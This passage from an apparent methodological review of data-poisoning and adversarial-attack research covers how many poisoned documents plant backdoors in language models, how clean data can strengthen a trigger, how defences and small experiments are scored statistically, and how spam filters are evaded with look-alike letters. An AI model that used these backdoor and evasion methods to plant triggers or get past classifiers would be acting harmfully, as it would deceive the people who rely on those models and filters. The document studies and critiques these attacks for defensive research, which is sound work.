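Researchers usually state a poisoner's budget as a poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this can make comparisons meaningless. They kept the rate at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisons from 5 to 500. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. An evaluator comparing the two attacks at a 1% rate could therefore rank either one higher by choosing the size of the dataset.

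Measuring poison as a percentage of the training data also made attacks on large language models look impractical, since 0.1% of a huge training set is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

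The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the poisoning rate varied about twentyfold with little effect on the result.

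Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted the results with the formula

attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula is a description of these runs and not a law. An automated search picked it, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

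It is surprising that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because extra clean data should dilute the poison. Larger models may make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by fine-tuning 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for following harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour on the first two tasks.

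Bowen and colleagues used datasets that were all the same size, so their results can't settle whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples matters more. The results do help explain why the number needed for an attack might stay constant as models and datasets grow together. But learning speed can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues saw little effect from extra clean data even when they kept model size fixed.

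Three results from 2025 and 2026 limit how far the figure of 250 applies. One is that the number of poisoned documents needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for one of their harder attacks, which used a rare string as the trigger, while keeping the training set at 100 billion tokens. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the finished agent produced the attacker's command on 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that reliably made models produce gibberish, it did so on 1.4%. These figures come from single training runs, and the rate and number of poisoned documents fell together, so the test can't separate their effects. It does show that the number needed for a simple behaviour like gibberish is a poor guide to the number needed for a complicated one.

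Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a large share of each training batch, the model needed to see more of them to learn a backdoor. They suspect that this learning takes a certain number of separate training steps.

The largest complication is that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer in German had written the lists in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary model had written in response to requests without that name, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and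 twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned data can't learn whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or the task, because the two always appear together. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger lets the model learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. An image classifier behaved in the same way. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled 9.8% of these as 7 when trained on the poisoned images alone, and 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

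This is more consistent with Souly and colleagues' results than it first appears, because all their training sets contained plenty of clean data for contrast. In their test of a backdoor for harmful requests, for example, they paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. They found that unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor once there is enough contrast. A poisoning result therefore needs to be reported with the number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset and a description of the clean data. The poisoning rate can be calculated from the first two but can't replace them.

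### How defences are scored

A defence may filter the training data, change the training procedure or repair the finished model. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate and clean accuracy with and without the defence. A good defence lowers the attack success rate while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

The number of poisoned documents that get through a filter can matter more than the percentage it catches. A filter that removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents, so that 250 remain. The filter is still useful because the attacker needs ten times as many documents, but it doesn't rule out the attack.

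Early papers on backdoor defences used different attacks, networks and datasets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *BackdoorBench* that this often made comparisons unfair and sometimes led to false conclusions. Their benchmark provides common code for 16 attacks and 27 defences. They ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using five poisoning rates, four network designs and four datasets, for a total of 11,492 evaluations.

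Backdoor defences are often tested on easy benchmarks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Most tests used visible patches and wrong labels, which are easier to detect than subtle triggers on correctly labelled images. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that success on the easy datasets did not carry over to the harder ones.

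They also found that papers almost never tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This gap is at least as serious for poisoning as for evasion, because almost any change to the training procedure can spoil poisons designed for the old one. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, standard training cut the clean-label backdoor's success from 86% to 1%, even though it wasn't designed as a defence. A new defence that changes the training procedure could produce an equally large drop by accident. In a proper test, the attacker designs the poisons against the defended procedure, which means running the defence as part of the search for them.

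The defender's knowledge of the backdoor can also distort a score. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and in a smaller model it fell almost to zero. But a defender can write these examples only after guessing what the backdoor does. Hu and colleagues instead put their poisoned agents through further stages of ordinary training for helpfulness, safety and tool use. In their most successful attack, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

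Clarke and colleagues' experiments show a problem with defences that check each source of data separately. A defender who trained a trial model on only the 5,000 suspicious lists would see no German and might approve them, even though the same lists create a backdoor when included in the full dataset.

### Certified defences by voting

Some defences come with a proof that no small set of poisoned examples can change a given prediction. A common design, deep partition aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and returns their most common prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so one added example can affect only one model. The proof holds however the attacker chose the poisoned examples, because it treats any affected model as entirely under the attacker's control.

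Suppose a mail provider trains 11 spam filters in this way, and 8 of them label a message "spam" while 3 label it "not spam". An attacker who controls two of the filters can change the vote to 6 against 5 at worst, and the answer stays the same. With three, the vote could become 5 against 6. The answer is therefore certified against two added examples. In general, each added example can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes, so the answer is safe as long as

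2 × number of added examples < votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up.

Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part from the original.

Certified accuracy now depends on the number of poisons. The table shows the votes on five test messages.

| Votes for the correct label | Votes for the wrong label | Added examples the correct answer is certain to survive |
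|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | Already wrong |

The ensemble's clean accuracy is 80%. Its certified accuracy is 60% against two poisons, 40% against three and 20% against five. The provider can compute all these figures after training the 11 filters once, without running any attack.

The certificate also applies to inputs that contain a trigger, but it guarantees only that the poison did not change the answer. If a triggered message receives 9 votes for "not spam" and the attacker added no more than three examples, filters trained on clean data would also have let it through. That answer might still be wrong, because a trigger can work as an evasion attack on a clean model.

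Protecting against more poisoned examples requires more models, each trained on less data. An answer can be certified against 250 added examples only if it wins by at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among them would leave about 100 images for each. For a large language model, it would mean training 501 separate models, each on about 0.2% of the text.

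## Chance variation in small experiments

Large poisoning benchmarks repeat their attacks many times, but smaller studies often train each model once and test it on a couple of thousand inputs. In a study that small, a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point may come from the poison or from chance, and telling which requires some simple statistics.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026) describe an experiment of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They trained three classical models on each dataset: two linear classifiers (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, or SVM) and a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote. They then poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images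 and trained each model again. One attack gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. The other created a backdoor by adding a 3 × 3 pixel white square to the corner of some images and relabelling them as class 0.

Khan and Abusaqer have modest aims for what they call a "compact and reproducible benchmark study", which is intended partly for students and proposes no new attack or defence. They measure the backdoor properly, using the attack success rate among triggered test images that do not already belong to class 0.

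### Accuracy drops counted in images

The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when some of its training labels were wrong. Drops are in percentage points, with the number of test images in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 (48) | 4.15 (83) | 7.05 (141) |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 (55) | 3.55 (71) | 4.95 (99) |
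| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 (11) | 0.35 (7) | 0.75 (15) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 (38) | 3.20 (64) | 5.00 (100) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 (103) | 6.60 (132) | 6.00 (120) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 (14) | 0.60 (12) | 0.20 (4) |

The random forest's losses on MNIST are 11, 7 and 15 images out of 2,000, so they do not rise steadily with the poisoning rate. On Fashion-MNIST they fall from 14 images to 4 while the number of wrong labels quadruples. Extra wrong labels are unlikely to help a model, so chance probably accounts for much of this pattern.

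The size of the chance effect follows from a short calculation. Count each test image as 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. If the model is right with probability p, this value has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images:

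standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the clean forest on MNIST, the standard error is √(0.9475 × 0.0525 / 2,000) = 0.0050, or 0.50 points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a score of 94.75% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 93.8% and 95.7%. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks and found that the spread in results matched this formula well.

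The variances of two independent measurements add, so the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the forest's accuracies of 94.75% and 94.00%, it is √(0.50² + 0.53²) = 0.73 points. The drop of 0.75 points is therefore about one standard error. It would have to reach about 1.4 points, or 29 images, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. None of the forest's drops is close to that size. Logistic regression's drop of 7.05 points on MNIST has a standard error of 1.07 points, so it is more than six standard errors from zero.

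Of the 18 drops in the table, 11 pass this test. But Khan and Abusaqer also made 18 comparisons for the backdoor, and even if poisoning had no effect, about two of the 36 comparisons would pass by chance on average. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a study of the MNIST test set, describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors, and seven of the 11 drops still pass.

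There is therefore good evidence that label flipping hurt the linear models more than the forest, but it is unclear whether it hurt the forest at all. It is also unclear whether 10% flipping was the SVM's "worst condition" on Fashion-MNIST, as Khan and Abusaqer describe it, because the SVM classified only 12 more images correctly at 20%.

All six of the forest's changes are losses, but they are closer to two independent observations than to six because the three losses on each dataset share one clean model. If that model happened to do well on its 2,000 test images, all three poisoned models would look worse by comparison. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than the six losses may suggest.

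### Paired tests

Every model for a dataset was tested on the same 2,000 images, but the calculation so far treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets. An unusually hard set of images would lower both scores and leave the difference nearly unchanged, so the unpaired calculation often overstates the uncertainty in that difference.

McNemar's test takes advantage of this by ignoring the images that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of images that only the clean model classifies correctly, and c the number that only the poisoned model classifies correctly. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b − c typically differs from zero by about √(b + c). The test statistic is

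z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Yadav and Bottou give an example in which two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 digits. In an unpaired comparison, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant. But if the first classifier fails on 40 images that the second gets right, and the second fails on only 10 that the first gets right, a paired comparison gives z = 30 / √50 = 4.2, which is strong evidence that the second is better.

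Khan and Abusaqer report accuracies, which give b − c but not b + c. On MNIST, the clean forest made 105 errors and the forest poisoned by flipping 20% of the labels made 120, so b − c = 15. If the poisoned forest repeated 84 of the clean forest's errors, then b = 36, c = 21 and z = 1.99, which is just significant. If it repeated only 55, then b = 65, c = 50 and z = 1.40. Both cases give the same accuracies, so readers can't run the test without the two counts or the models' individual predictions.

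Even a paired test has trouble detecting effects this small. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, studied two language test sets with 1,725 and 1,821 items. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points on the first set and 1.0 on the second for a paired test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers that claimed records on these sets reported average gains of about 0.6 points.

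Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If flipping labels really lowered the forest's accuracy by 0.75 points, an unpaired test on 2,000 images would show a significant drop less than one time in five. The drop would be significant only when chance had inflated it to at least 1.4 points, nearly twice the true value.

### The backdoor and the missing clean-model figure

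With 5% of the MNIST training images poisoned, the backdoored logistic regression scored 90.10% and the clean model 90.05%, a difference of one test image. But when the trigger was added, the backdoored model classified 98.56% of eligible images as class 0. Three of the 18 backdoored models were more accurate than their clean counterparts, and a fourth was exactly as accurate. The largest loss in accuracy, 3.30 points for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST, is 2.4 standard errors and is not statistically significant after correcting for 36 comparisons.

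The success rates are far too high to be sampling error. About 1,800 of the 2,000 test images belong to classes other than 0, so the standard error of the 98.56% is roughly 0.3 points. Some models reached 100%, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. The "rule of three" is a better guide in such cases. If an attack never fails in n attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3 / 1,800, or 0.17%.

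A clean model may also assign some triggered images to the target class, so a high success rate does not prove that the poison caused the errors. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, call the share of such images the "clean-label floor". In their tests on CIFAR-10, a clean model mistook 0.1% of triggered trucks for deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, because it confuses dogs with cats even without the trigger. The floor can be much higher when the trigger also works as an evasion attack. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), specially designed triggers succeeded up to 45.65% of the time on a clean model and up to 98.98% after poisoning, so nearly half of the best result might have been possible without poison.

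Khan and Abusaqer do not report this figure. A small white square probably has little effect on most clean models, but it may affect their linear ones. The set-up first rescales each pixel according to how much it varies in the training data. The corner pixels of clothing pictures are almost always black, so a white one becomes an extreme value after rescaling. Even a small weight on such a pixel could then push many images towards the same class, which might or might not be class 0. Checking this would only require running the clean models on the triggered images.

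### Sources of variation between runs

A study that trains each model once also can't show how much its results would vary with repeated training. Khan and Abusaqer used the random seed 42 throughout, which fixes the chance elements of a run. This makes their results repeatable, but a different seed would change the images selected, the labels flipped and the forest grown.

Changing the random seed can affect a model's accuracy more than the data or methods a study is comparing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared ways to train language models to reason in Greek and built five more training sets to try to raise accuracy. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been interpreting.

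Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of variation at a time over 200 runs on each of five tasks, holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data contributed the most variance. Starting weights generally contributed less than half as much, about the same amount as the order in which the model saw the training examples. Many researchers repeat a run with only new starting weights, which leaves out the largest source. Starting weights should matter even less for logistic regression, because it has a single best solution that training approaches from any starting point.

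When two runs differ in accuracy, one model may really be better, or it may just suit the test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with the test images. Networks trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 did differ in quality. Their standard deviation was 0.56 points, while luck with the test images would explain only 0.22.

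Jordan's reassuring result for long training does not hold when the test data differ from the training data, and attacked images differ from ordinary training images by design. Robustness can vary much more than accuracy between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one attack budget, a verifier could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. Networks that did well on 50 of these images also did well on the other 50, so the differences between networks were not just due to the choice of test images.

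The 28.9-point figure is probably not typical. Le and Cao found it at a budget where certified robustness falls steeply, and the largest figure for networks that detect frost in images of Mars was 11.8 points. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so some differences may reflect how easy a network is to verify. Le and Cao note that 11 earlier papers claimed gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Networks trained for certification may vary less, but readers can't know without repeated runs.

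The randomness in the evasion attack itself seems to have little effect. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained models, the scores hardly changed.

The results of poisoning attacks also depend on which examples are poisoned. Wu and colleagues report that backdoor results often fluctuate widely when researchers repeat an attack with randomly chosen examples. In their tests, the method of choosing examples mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

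Results vary most when an attack is just beginning to work. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) put a backdoor into a language model that flags malicious prompts, using three seeds for each number of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Average attack success | Standard deviation across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
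| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

The attack seems weaker with 22 poisoned examples than with 21, but the difference is small compared with the spread between seeds. Each seed set the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the data order, so these results can't show which of the three mattered most. An attack that nearly always works leaves much less room for variation. Dey and Islam measured an average success rate of 99.73% over three runs, with a spread of 0.15 points.

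Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor success rates, which range from 96.67% to 100%, would therefore probably change little with another seed. This is less certain for the drops in accuracy. Some small studies are also less stable. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, reports a standard deviation of 8 points in clean accuracy across five sets of starting weights.

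### How many test images and how many runs

Researchers can work out the necessary sample size before an experiment. They choose the smallest difference Δ that they care about and the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For an unpaired comparison at the 5% significance level with 80% power, each model needs

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

test images. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a one-point difference near 95% accuracy takes

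2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 2.8² / 0.01² ≈ 7,450

images per model. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 29,800. With 2,000 images, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is about 1.9 points.

A paired test usually needs fewer images. Its formula replaces 2 × p(1 − p) with the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,100 images if that share is 4% and about 1,600 if it is 2%.

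Testing on more images is usually easy. Khan and Abusaqer trained on 8,000 of MNIST's 70,000 images and could have tested the same models on the other 62,000. The standard error of the forest's accuracy would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.09 points, and the 0.75-point drop, if it persisted, would have been clearly significant even without a paired test.

More test images make the comparison of two particular models more precise, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same images don't show whether the result would hold on other images. A claim about an attack in general needs both enough images and enough runs.

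The number of runs needed comes from a similar formula, with the variance between runs in place of p(1 − p). Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it with a power of 90% and their standard deviation of 4.4 points, and found that they would need about 11 runs of each configuration to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. They were unable to do that many runs in either case. With the 21.7-point spread that Lelle found at 22 poisoned examples, detecting a 10-point difference in attack success would take about 99 runs of each kind.

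Targeted poisoning attacks require a new model for every trial, so studies often run few trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that this leads to wide error bars. If an attack succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the standard error is 11 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to 72%.

Classical models train quickly on 8,000 small images, so repeating such an experiment 20 or more times is realistic. Each repetition would draw new images, flip new labels and compare the poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same images. This could make the results much more reliable. In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and gave a false positive in about 10% of cases where there was no improvement.

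## Attack strength and baselines in small experiments

More test images and training runs reduce chance variation, but they can't correct for a weak attack or an unfair comparison. Readers can often spot these errors from a study's published settings.

*Evasion Attacks*, by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, describes its experiments in enough detail to check them. They trained a small network on MNIST for two passes through the training data, and it classified 98.63% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. They then attacked it with FGSM, which takes a single step, and PGD, which takes many. In a second experiment, they made small edits to text messages and recorded how a spam filter responded. They call the study educational and deliberately narrow, propose no new attack, and warn that MNIST is far simpler than modern image recognition.

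### An attack that can't cross the region

The PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so no pixel could move more than 0.20 from its random starting point. The table compares this limit with the range of pixel values each budget allows.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Range for a mid-grey pixel | Range for a black or white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
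| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The usual rule is that an attack's steps should add up to at least 2ε, and this attack met it only for budgets up to 0.10. The shortfall matters less on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to pure black or white. A black pixel can't get darker, so its range is only half as wide. At budgets of 0.15 and 0.20, the attack fell short mainly for the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes. At 0.30, it also fell short for many others, since a black pixel that started at 0 could reach only 0.20.

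The PGD accuracies above a budget of 0.10 may therefore be too high. The error could matter at 0.15, where the network still classified a third of the digits correctly, but hardly at 0.30, where it got only 41 of 10,000 right. The main finding would still hold, because a stronger attack would make the network look even more vulnerable. The shape of the curve is less reliable, because the attack gets weaker relative to the budget as the budget grows. Its fixed step is half the budget at 0.02 but only a thirtieth of it at 0.30.

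PGD did more damage than FGSM at every budget, so the usual check that an iterative attack beats a one-step attack would not have caught this mistake. It is more visible in other studies. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in computer traffic, and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. The average was 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01 and 0.713 under FGSM, so the more thorough attack looked weaker. With steps of 0.10, the average under PGD fell to 0.674. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the anomaly to the way they scaled their data, but ten steps of 0.01 can't use up a budget of 0.30 on any kind of data.

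Scaling the step size with the budget fixes this. Twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget, as in the common setting described earlier, would take no longer to run. Carlini and colleagues also advise plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps to see whether it levels off. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD fooled an undefended ImageNet network in a median of three steps, but some images took thousands.

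### A defence tested on images made for another model

Hummel and colleagues also tried a defence that rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, an idea from *Feature Squeezing* (2017). At a budget of 0.15, it raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. But both figures come from the same attacked images, which PGD had made against the undefended network. The second figure therefore measures transfer, or how well images made to fool one model also fool another.

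Attacked images usually fool a model less often if they were made for a different one, so almost any change to the model could raise accuracy. A second network trained with a different random seed and no defence would probably also have scored above 32.47% on these images. Without such a baseline, a gain of 14 points is hard to interpret.

The rounding may have raised accuracy by doing little more than shrinking the attack slightly. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they lie 1/15, or about 0.067, apart, so a black pixel that the attack raised to 0.15 rounds down to 0.133. Linear interpolation between the PGD accuracies at 0.10 and 0.15 gives 46.7% at a budget of 0.133, almost exactly the reported figure. The close match is partly luck, because the real curve is not a straight line. At a budget of 0.11, the rounding could help the attacker, because a black pixel raised to 0.11 rounds up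 to 0.133.

An adaptive test would run PGD against the network with the rounding in place, computing the gradient as if the rounding were smooth. It would also need larger steps, since a pixel may take seven steps of 0.01 to reach the next level. Some of the gain might survive this test, because an attacker limited to 0.15 can't raise a black pixel past the 0.133 level, but the results on the transferred images don't measure how much.

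In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), adaptive attackers beat a coarser form of rounding, which turned every pixel pure black or white, on every MNIST image they tried. The average L2 change was 3.86, about what it takes to move 60 black pixels halfway to white. Changes that large would break a limit of 0.15 per pixel, so the result doesn't show how well 16 levels work at that limit. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past a detector based on such methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 just by using stronger settings for existing attacks.

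*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) lists both of the errors described above, an attack that stops too early and one that ignores the defence. Taking larger steps, or more of them, corrects the first. The second is harder to detect because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an attack is adaptive. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". Hummel and colleagues claim little more than that for the rounding, which they call an "illustrative baseline". A comparison with adversarial training would have helped readers judge the 46.56%, since the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy at twice the budget.

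### An error bar for the wrong source of variation

Hummel and colleagues repeated the PGD attack from five random starts at a budget of 0.15. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, and the defence gained between 14.08 and 14.60 points. They conclude that the gain is far larger than the variation between runs. This is true of repeated attacks, but all five runs attacked the same trained network, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from retraining.

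Between budgets of 0.10 and 0.15, accuracy falls by about 8.5 points for every 0.01 added to the budget, so a second network that tolerated changes just 0.01 larger might score 8 points higher at the same budget.

Published evidence on this is mixed. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports three runs of each of several training methods on MNIST. Accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.07 points for ordinary training and 0.06 for adversarial training, but up to 1.49 for methods that attack only some of the training images. But the ordinary networks kept only 0.29% accuracy, which left little room for variation. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the number of directions in which a small change fools an MNIST network differed only slightly across five training seeds. By contrast, the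 certified accuracy of the ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained varied greatly at budgets where it was falling steeply. Certified accuracy is a different measure, but accuracy under PGD is also falling steeply at a budget of 0.15.

Training on MNIST for two epochs takes little computing time, so it would be practical to train ten networks and attack each one. The spread in the defence's gain across these networks would matter as much as the spread in accuracy.

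The five attack runs would have been more useful as restarts, with a digit counted as broken if any run fools the network. A standard deviation of 0.07 points is 7 digits, which is roughly what we would see if about 200 digits had an even chance of surviving each run. In that case, combining the five runs would lower accuracy by almost another point.

### Optimised attacks beside fixed edits

For the text experiment, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to recognise spam. It classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then took a few spam messages, replaced some letters with digits ("netw0rk"), added spaces and appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of these edits made the model accept a spam message it had previously detected. They conclude that vulnerability is "strongly modality-dependent", meaning that it differs between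 images and text.

But the two experiments also differ in attack strength. On images, PGD used the network's gradients to search for the most damaging change to each of 10,000 digits. The text experiment used edits fixed in advance, with no search for more damaging ones. The image network looks stable under weak attacks too, keeping 97.67% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.02.

One spam message suggests that the spam filter was sensitive to edits. The filter originally gave the message a spam probability near 0, but the letter substitutions raised it to nearly 1. These edits helped the filter, but an attacker who searched for edits would keep those that lower the probability.

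Optimised attacks on text can be very effective. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which Hummel and colleagues cite, reports an attack that cut the accuracy of almost all its target models to below 10% by changing fewer than 20% of the words. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, describe an earlier attack that alters letters in the most important words. It cut accuracy on a set of emails from 99% to 40%.

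The clearest evidence comes from studies that keep the type of data fixed and change only the attack. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on spam text messages. The table shows the share of the spam that two of the filters still caught under attack.

| Change to the messages | BERT, trained by the team | A public DistilBERT model |
|---|---|---|
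| None | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 65.8% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 41.3% | 31.9% |

A researcher who tried only deleted letters might conclude that both filters are robust. Added spaces seriously damage only the public model. Look-alike letters suggest the opposite, and Salman and colleagues confirmed that messages containing them arrive intact on real phones.

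Images and text may still differ in how easy they are to attack. Text can't be changed by small continuous amounts, and edits have to preserve its meaning. A study could separate this difference from attack strength by testing both fixed and optimised changes on both kinds of data, using random noise of the same size as the attack as the fixed change to images. Even then, a brightness change of 0.15 and three altered letters can't be compared in a common unit. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their result may reflect the particular model, data and edits, and does not show that such filters are robust in general.

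### What MNIST can and can't show

Some defences look much better on MNIST than they are because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each pixel to black or white barely changes a digit, but it erases most changes smaller than 0.5. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that this rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) argues that rounding makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does. Any new defence on MNIST should therefore beat this baseline. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the leading defence of the time did not do much better than rounding.

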